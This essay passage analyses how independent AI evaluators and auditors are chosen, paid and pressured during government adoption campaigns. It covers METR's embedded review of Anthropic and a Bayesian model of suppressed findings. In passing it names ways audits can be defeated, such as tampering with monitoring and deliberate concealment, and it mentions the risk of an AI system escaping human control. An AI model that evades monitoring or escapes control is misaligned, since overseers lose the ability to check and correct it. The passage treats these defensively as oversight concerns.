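The democratic objection to insulation is harder to answer. Voters choose a president to run the government, and officials whom the president can't dismiss may frustrate what voters asked for. Roberts argued that when a government uses its power badly, the public should know "whom to blame". He also argued that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. That is a fair concern for an AI evaluator whose budget depends on a few committee chairs, some of whom will represent districts with many data centres.

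I think this objection is right about decisions but mostly wrong about findings. Being able to fire the people who report a danger makes a president less accountable to voters.

But evaluators also have some power because they choose what to look for, and they may care more about certain dangers than the public does. A reasonable compromise would let the president or a minister add questions by written, published instruction, while the evaluators kept the right to pursue others. If ministers wanted a test stopped, they would have to put that in writing too.

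## Can evaluators outside government stay independent?

A president may be able to dismiss CAISI's director, but not the staff of a non-profit such as METR. This is the main advantage of private evaluators when a government wants a favourable answer. But they still depend on others to choose them, pay them, give them access to the model and let them publish. At present, the developer often controls most of this.

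### Why the choice of evaluator matters

Who chooses a private auditor may matter more than who pays it, though critics often focus on payment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. If one agency refused to give the top grade, a bank could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Securities backed by risky mortgages kept their top grades until the housing market collapsed.

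An evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a similar problem:

cost of a critical report = increase in the chance of losing the client × profit expected from that client

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator expects to earn $20 million from a developer over the next five years, and that a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 10 percentage points. The report costs the evaluator $2 million in expected revenue. If a neutral body assigns the work, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, that cost falls to almost nothing, even if the money still comes from the developer.

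Evaluators who charge nothing can still lose access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the leading models.

### The promise to embed evaluators

The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. They could watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff. This would let them check whether a company keeps its safety promises.

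Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

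Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, and it may be. But an alarming report about a leading model could put off Accenture's customers, so it has something like a dual mandate. Its commercial interest, like a government's adoption campaign, favors wider use of AI.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. They still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to Stan's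 *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, and new firms have the most to lose by objecting. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It would usually remove secret details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

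Some of the security measures under discussion could weaken the findings. One idea was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work, which might discourage employees from speaking frankly. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would make companies harder to compare and leave each team more dependent on a single host.

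### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an embedded evaluator can achieve under better terms. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

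METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate of the speedup was 1.9 times when based on scores on Anthropic's own capability index, but fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The result therefore depends a lot on choices that outsiders would want to check.

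Evaluators outside government mostly can't stay independent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason concerns safety as well as commercial interests, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help everyone do it. But outsiders can't tell whether every redaction was necessary.

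The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October give METR some protection. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

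METR used its right to describe the gaps and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they didn't when CAISI's reports paused in June.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Murrie's experiment, a short meeting with a lawyer and the promise of a modest fee shifted forensic experts' scores. Anthropic now encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. This improves access, but it could unintentionally make evaluators more sympathetic to the company they are evaluating.

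So far, METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could make that criticism only because it had seen both versions.

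In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on expectations for future models.

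METR was able to publish these criticisms, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But they are a limited test of how much criticism Anthropic will tolerate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would be a harder test.

Other evaluators could easily copy one of METR's practices. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of an earlier Anthropic risk report. One reviewed the text METR had originally received, and the other took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could see what Anthropic had planned to tell them before an outsider objected.

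### The White House Accord

The Trump administration now wants more developers to use outside evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

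A company that had no auditor when the White House made this announcement had four weeks to find one. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what good controls are. If companies can choose and pay their own auditors, they can choose lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues had already warned that the accord endorses self-regulation and risks devaluing independent verification.

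Even so, the deadline may do some good, because it commits companies that might otherwise have let in no auditors and makes it easy to notice when a company doesn't have one. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm with little access and no right to publish. Outsiders should therefore ask to see the contracts before they treat an auditor's presence as reassurance. From January, the administration will also be able to say that independent auditors are checking America's leading AI companies, whether or not those auditors can see much.

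### What three states require

State lawmakers have gone further than Congress. They often use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the state laws as they stood in October 2026. Three are particularly relevant:

| Law | What developers must do | Who approves evaluators | Timing |
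|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing, because using a designated evaluator is voluntary | Government Operations Agency | Evaluators that want the designation need it by 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing, because the pilot is voluntary | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five evaluators | Passed in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an outside audit every year | No body specified | Audits start in 2028 |

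California's agency will look for "expertise, independence, and documented methods" in evaluators. The scheme is voluntary for developers, so its value depends on whether customers, insurers or courts start asking for evaluations. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

In Connecticut, if an approved evaluator verifies a company's system against the state's risk standards, the company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which could help it defend itself if sued. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, but it also strengthens their incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. The state approves at most five evaluators, so it should at least be able to watch them closely.

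Only Illinois requires developers to be audited, and its audits cover catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law doesn't specify who decides whether they are. An auditor with no shares in a developer could still badly want next year's contract. If Illinois's courts or officials consider such an auditor financially independent, the rule will do little to keep audits independent.

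The three schemes would work better together. Illinois requires developers to be audited, and California has an official check on evaluators' quality. None of the schemes appears to have a neutral body assign an auditor to each developer. Their one political advantage is that the president can't dismiss the state officials who run them. However, Congress could override the states, and state politicians may have their own reasons to please developers, particularly in California, where several of the largest are based.

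### A neutral body to assign auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body to act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. They say AI safety claims currently rely "entirely" on developers' own tests and on evaluators the developers select. That overlooks AISI and CAISI, but it fairly describes much of the private market.

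Under their plan, Congress would create the clearinghouse and have the government directly oversee AI auditing firms. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards and accredit the firms that met them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new auditing firms trying to enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor, so the developer couldn't reward a firm for leniency by hiring it again.

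An opt-in scheme is easier to pass, but the developers with the most to hide can stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that the clearinghouse is needed partly because *Slaughter* and an earlier Supreme Court ruling, *Loper Bright*, have weakened independent agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But a federal clearinghouse would have the same weakness as those agencies, because the president could probably dismiss whoever ran it.

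Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed plan in November, and theirs would be compulsory. Developers would pay fees in advance into a shared fund, with larger fees for more complex work. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would manage the money. An evaluation would then go as follows:

1. Evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan, which names the version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
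2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms chooses among the bids, looking at technical quality before price. The developer can object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't choose the winner.
3. If the developer won't hand over some evidence, it must propose an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The fund pays the evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as completing data collection. They don't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
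5. If the developer disputes a technical finding, a second team that had no part in the original work reviews it. Any disagreement that remains stays on the record.

The second team's pay would come from a reserve that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block. The reserve could also fund repeat tests, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. The evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents.

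Most of the institutions in this plan don't exist yet, as its writers acknowledge. Some of the writers also work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business from a compulsory scheme. The plan's publication rules are a bigger weakness when the government wants adoption. The developer and the body overseeing the evaluators would get the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. If that body belonged to the government, officials could know about a danger in detail while the public saw only the short statement.

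### How governments can still apply pressure

Government officials can't fire private evaluators, but they can penalise those who displease the government, most obviously through licensing. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have an assessment every six months from evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. Officials there could refuse to renew a critic's licence and cite its methods as the reason. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete. That is sensible, but the field changes so fast that officials could call almost any evaluator's methods obsolete.

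An overseer outside government could still face political pressure. The usual model for proposals to oversee AI is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that polices American companies' auditors. The law requires companies to fund it, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints its members and can remove them. The commission removed the board's chairman in 2021, under Joe Biden, and a later chair left in 2025, under Donald Trump, after the commission's new head reportedly asked for her resignation. Non-profit status doesn't stop a new government from replacing the people in charge, though neither departure shows that anyone changed an inspection.

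Governments can also influence evaluators through public contracts. A consulting firm that sells AI services to ministries could lose far more by offending ministers than it earns from evaluation. After the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, such a firm has reason to worry about retaliation even if nobody threatens it.

A shared fund wouldn't necessarily balance these interests. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. This arrangement is reassuring partly because a pollution regulator and a polluting industry often want different answers. In AI, a government promoting adoption and the developers may want the same answer, in which case joint funding would need other safeguards, such as fees fixed in law and reviewers whom neither funder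 appoints.

Governments also control access to classified information, which private evaluators may need to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate. Officials can refuse them a security clearance without explaining why. In August, the White House planned to show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Evaluators outside that group can't check whether the government's tests are strict or fairly applied.

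More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government could publish the procedure, the categories of risk and who makes the final decision without revealing the test questions.

By 15 December, Anthropic aims to publish its ideas for what governments could do to help embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Government money would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on ministers. Having several funders with different interests, none of which could end the work alone, would probably be safer than relying on either developers or government.

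### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's review of AI research, now called the International AI Safety Report, is better protected from any single government. According to Computer Weekly, 27 countries selected him to lead it. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of a panel that advises on it, but Bengio and the other writers have the final say over the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of the main reports line by line, so a country that dislikes a sentence can hold out for a milder one.

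The United States backed the first full report in January 2025, under Biden. It declined to back the second in February 2026, under Trump, but the report came out anyway. The episode shows how little one government can do to stop publication, although declining to endorse a report isn't evidence of trying to change it. By contrast, officials who disliked a CAISI report could hold it back.

The writers control the report's text, but the project relies on a government with its own AI adoption campaign. Britain's AISI has provided the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. If Britain withdrew that support, the writers would keep their editorial freedom but might struggle to produce a report.

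Bengio's International AI Safety Report also relies mostly on what others have published, unlike the British and American institutes, which tested Kimi K3 together. If a developer redacts the best evidence from METR's assessment, the report can't include it either. Thirty governments might then endorse a careful summary that lacks that evidence.

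## How much should a favourable assessment count during an adoption campaign?

A favourable assessment from a government that wants people to adopt the technology should still raise a reader's confidence, but by less than it otherwise would. How much less depends largely on how often unfavourable findings go unpublished. We can estimate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The numbers in this section are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for any AI evaluator.

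### What suppression does to a pass

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 700 are safe for their intended use and 300 aren't. Before seeing any assessment, a reader should give a system picked at random a 70% chance of being safe. Evaluators then test every system. They find a serious problem in 80% of the unsafe ones and raise a false alarm about 10% of the safe ones.

If the evaluators report honestly, 630 safe systems pass, along with 60 unsafe ones whose faults they missed. A system that passes therefore has a 91% chance of being safe (630 out of 690).

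Now suppose that officials turn half of the unfavourable findings into passes. Another 35 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones then pass. A system with a pass now has only a 79% chance of being safe (665 out of 845). Changing 155 of the 1,000 reports has more than doubled the chance that a system with a pass is unsafe, from 9% to 21%.

The suppression rate, s, is the probability that someone withholds an unfavourable finding or turns it into a favourable one. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. When suppressed findings become passes:

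likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − 0.1 × (1 − s)) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × (1 − s))

The reader revises a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. For example, a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. With no suppression, the ratio is 4.5, so the odds become 31.5 to 3, which is a 91% chance.

| Suppression rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance the system is safe after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 91% |
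| 0.25 | 2.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

At a rate of 1 every system passes, so a pass tells the reader nothing.

A published failure is equally strong evidence that a system is unsafe when a smaller share of failures is published. Suppression removes the same share of failures from safe and unsafe systems, so a published failure is still eight times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. A reader who sees one should lower the probability they give to the system being safe to 23%, however much pressure the evaluators were under.

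All this assumes that officials want systems to pass. When a system comes from a rival country, they may want it to fail. If officials turned half of the passes into failures, a failure would lower the chance that the system is safe only to 59%, while a pass would be as strong evidence as if they had not interfered. For this reason, CAISI's finding that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models is persuasive.

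For a single report, only the average suppression rate matters. Someone who thinks officials are equally likely to suppress everything or nothing should treat a pass as if the rate were 0.5.

An evaluator's record gives some idea of how often it suppresses failing results. With these numbers, an honest evaluator would fail 31% of systems, so it would pass ten in a row about 2% of the time. An evaluator that suppressed half of its failing results would do so about 19% of the time. A long run of passes is therefore a reason for suspicion, unless developers submit only their safest systems. AISI's critical reports on leading American models are evidence against suppression.

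The Gujarat pollution audits show how often violators can pass when plants choose and pay their auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found 59%, so at least 88% of the violations went unreported (though some auditors probably never took a reading). If 88% of unsafe AI systems passed their assessments, a pass would raise the chance that a system is safe from 70% to only 72%.

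### When no report appears

Officials may find it easier to withhold a bad finding than to falsify it. If they only withhold findings, every published pass is genuine and raises the chance that a system is safe to the full 91%, but a missing report becomes a warning. If officials withhold half of the unfavourable findings, 155 of the 1,000 systems have no report, and 120 of those are unsafe. A reader who knows that evaluators tested a system but sees no report should put its chance of being safe at 23%, the same as if officials had published an unfavourable finding.

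The economic theory of voluntary disclosure takes this further. Suppose every developer has an accurate grade from A to D, which it can publish or withhold but can't forge. Developers with an A publish. Readers assume that a silent developer has a B, C or D, so a developer with a B looks better if it publishes too. The same reasoning applies to those with a C. In the end only developers with a D stay silent, and readers can infer their grade.

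Readers can treat a missing report as a sign of bad news only if they know that a grade exists and that bad news is the only reason to hide it. Suppose that evaluators test half of the 1,000 systems without announcing which, and officials withhold half of the bad results. The chance that a system without a report is safe then falls only to 64%, because most such systems were never tested. If officials withhold good and bad results alike, a missing report is no evidence of either. The reported halt to CAISI's publications in June 2026 may have held back both kinds of result, so it does not justify concluding that a particular American model failed.

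Blanket secrecy also removes a warning sign, because outsiders can't tell that a particular result is missing when all results are withheld. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the new US process for advanced AI remained confidential, which makes missing results harder to notice. An evaluator could fix much of this with little effort by announcing each test when it starts.

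### When a second evaluator agrees

Passes from two honest evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated would together raise the estimated probability that a system is safe from 70% to 98%. When evaluators are under pressure, the value of the second pass depends on whether the same people are pressuring both of them.

Suppose the two evaluators each have a suppression rate of 0.5 but answer to different superiors who decide separately. The reader can then multiply the two likelihood ratios (1.58 × 1.58 ≈ 2.5), and the chance of safety rises to 85%.

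If one minister controls both, half of the time both evaluators report honestly, and half of the time the minister makes sure that both report a pass:

probability of two passes if the system is safe = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.905

probability of two passes if it is unsafe = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52

The likelihood ratio is then only 1.74, and the chance of safety is 80%, so the second report has added about one percentage point. A third pass would add nothing, and with ten passes the chance would fall to 76%. Honest evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, so ten unanimous passes suggest that someone arranged the result.

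AISI and its American counterpart answer to different governments, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two teams in the Cabinet Office. But both governments are campaigning for adoption, and their staff may share methods and blind spots.

Adding an adviser can leave a leader worse off. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The aligned adviser's information may be redundant, and the leader sometimes does better to exclude that adviser so that the better-informed one stays truthful.

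### A warning from an enthusiast

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to listen to biased advisers, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's. Myers applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998). Advisers who recommend something against their known bias alert a leader to a danger in a way that neutral advisers can't.

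The toy numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an adviser is enthusiastic about AI and objects only when the evidence is overwhelming, to 40% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones. The adviser's approval raises the chance that a system is safe to 79%, the same as a pass at a suppression rate of 0.5. But an objection lowers it to 6%, compared with 23% after a failure from the neutral evaluators. A minister who would cancel a launch only if the chance of safety fell below 20% could therefore be swayed by one objection from the enthusiast but not by one neutral report.

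In the basic model, officials hide strong and weak unfavourable findings at the same rate. In practice, weak ones are probably easier to hide, so an unfavourable report that comes out during an adoption campaign may deserve more weight than it gets in the model.

Bias can also make people look harder for evidence. Che and Kartik studied advisers who can withhold findings but can't falsify them. They found that a decision maker may gain from an adviser with a different opinion, because an adviser who wants to change the decision maker's mind has more reason to search.

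None of this justifies letting enthusiasts run safety assessments. The adviser in the example misses 60% of the unsafe systems, which harms the public even if the minister finds the advice useful. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) also argues that people will slant the information they give a sufficiently biased policymaker towards that policymaker's bias, so a minister set on adoption may never hear the objection. Rasmusen analyses an even worse case, where the person who wants a favourable answer picks or bribes the expert. The audience should then ignore the report, as it would at a suppression rate of 1.

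### Where real cases break the model

The model assumes that the tests are good. If evaluators could find a serious problem in only 20% of unsafe systems, rather than 80%, a pass would raise the probability that a system is safe to just 72%, even if they reported every result honestly. A pass from the better test would raise it further, even if half of the problems it found were suppressed. Independence can't make up for a weak test, and for the most serious risks, such as a system escaping human control, nobody knows how good the tests are.

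How much a pass should count also depends on how safe the reader thought the system was beforehand. A reader might give a new and powerful system a 30% chance of being safe. An honest pass would raise that to 66%, but a pass at a suppression rate of 0.5 would raise it only to 40%, so the system would still be more likely unsafe than safe.

The model also treats "safe" as a single question. The experts who called the Post Office's Horizon system robust hadn't checked whether its figures could prove theft. Their view was therefore almost no evidence on that point (its likelihood ratio was close to 1), even if nobody suppressed anything.

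The suppression rate varies. It is probably higher in the week before a launch than in a quiet year, and higher for a finding about a named supplier than for one about the industry. A reader should use the rate that fits the claim's timing and subject, which may differ from the evaluator's usual rate.

### How much the auditors could see

For audits of AI companies, readers can get a rough idea of the detection rate from how much the company let the auditors see. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 sort audits in this way:

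| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
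| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision they choose to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody had thought of |

Brundage and colleagues guessed, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and the two highest levels might be ready during 2027.

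At AAL-1, auditors might report that they spent three weeks querying a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might add that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that its staff followed the release procedure. A minister could say of either audit that independent experts had checked the system, and listeners couldn't tell which audit had taken place.

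The level describes how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, and it isn't a grade for the system. Auditors could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to fix some faults before the auditors publish. That is good for safety, but a favourable report may therefore follow an unfavourable draft, and readers should want to know what changed.

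The levels also deal mainly with deception by companies. Moving up a level raises the detection rate but doesn't necessarily lower the suppression rate. At AAL-3, the auditors' pay must come from someone other than the company, which removes one source of pressure but could add another if the payer is a government. Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits, to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to secrets. The most thorough audits could therefore be the easiest for ministers to influence. AAL-4's requirement for several independently selected teams that don't rely on one another would reduce that danger.

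### Assurance as British growth policy

The British government wants private industry to do much of the checking of AI systems, and it expects that industry to help AI spread. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September, Feryal Clark, a minister responsible for AI, wrote that assurance builds confidence and helps drive innovation and growth. The government told MPs the same day that a world-leading assurance market would help make Britain the most attractive home for businesses adopting AI, according to UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025).

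The department valued the British market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", so the firms that check AI will do best if many people use it. This is a weaker incentive than wanting to keep a client, because a single firm can't affect adoption much by passing one bad system. But the industry as a whole still has little reason to warn people off AI.

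The government has a good argument for its approach, which is that buyers who can trust the checks will adopt good systems and avoid bad ones, helping both growth and safety. But this works only if buyers can tell a careful check from a careless one, and the department admitted that they can't. It called the quality of assurance services "currently unclear" and said that none of the existing certificates for AI assurance skills came from an accredited organisation. It also cited a report finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

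The department's remedy was to build a profession of AI assessors. It planned a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, a study of what information they require from clients, and an £11 million fund for new methods. Ministers also said they would explore using the fund to support the government's AI adoption hubs. They held back from accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods, partly because a certificate might lead people to think experts agree when they don't. The plan did not cover the certification of AI products.

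These are sensible first steps, and the department is right to be cautious about certificates. Better training should raise the detection rate. But none of the planned actions changes who chooses or pays the assessor, so they may do little about suppression. If the plan succeeds, a company will be able to say that a certified professional checked its system, but the certificate will describe only the professional's training, not what the check found.

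The government has since divided the work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the computing institute BCS leads on the profession, AISI and the National Physical Laboratory work on innovation and measurement, and techUK, which represents technology companies, leads an industry advisory group. Industry advice is useful for practical questions, such as how to share confidential data, but would be less suitable for deciding how strict the checks should be.

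UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is preparing to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular system is safe.

### American agencies that check their own systems

In the US government, the agency that wants to use an AI system often also assesses it. The current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary obstacles.

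Each agency must have a chief AI officer who promotes adoption, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The same officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are "high-impact", oversees compliance with the safeguards, and can waive them.

A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

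The reviewer's comments stay on file, and the official who accepts the risk has to receive them, so the agency can't easily claim later that nobody raised a problem. But the reviewer works for an agency under orders to adopt AI faster.

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the officer approves them.

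Some of these weaknesses are older than the Trump administration. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memo with Joe Biden's 2024 version. Under Biden's memo, chief AI officers could also grant waivers, and they or an advisory board were responsible for the independent evaluation. Trump's rules allow a wider choice of internal reviewers, which could make the review more independent if an agency picks well. But they also introduced the exemption for pilots and dropped a requirement to notify the public in plain language.

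Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or postponed four others. Several large departments, including Commerce, Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

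FedScoop found few waivers in use. In one, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool. Agencies also relabelled some high-impact systems as not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied. The Department of Energy did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These may have been reasonable corrections, since office software often doesn't decide anything important. But outsiders should look at relabelled systems as well as waivers, because both can exempt a system from review.

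NASA provides a small example of an assurance that went beyond the assessment. A spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but NASA's own published list showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that staff were still developing the monitoring.

The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency can truthfully report that it has no high-impact systems that lack safeguards either because it tested everything or because it rarely applied the label.

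In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to apply the high-impact label less in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's advice that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for hiring decisions. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the decision rests on the official's judgement.

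That is a fair reading of "principal basis" if officials review the work independently, but a recruiter with 400 applications may accept the AI's ranking. Testing and monitoring could show how often this happens, but the office's advice exempts most such tools from both. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards.

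These labels cover a growing number of systems. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), the public descriptions are typically a single sentence and agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. When an agency has relabelled a system and published no test, readers have no result to learn from, so in the toy model the chance that the system is safe stays at 70%.

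### Questions to ask about an assurance claim

Anyone who hears that a government or company has checked an AI system and found it safe enough can ask:

- What did the evaluators test? The version, the safeguards and the intended use should match what people will actually get.
- What result would have counted as a failure, and did the evaluators write it down before they started?
- How often do these tests catch a fault that someone has planted on purpose? Without an answer, the reader is guessing at the detection rate.
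- Who could have changed, delayed or stopped the report, and would that person benefit from adoption?
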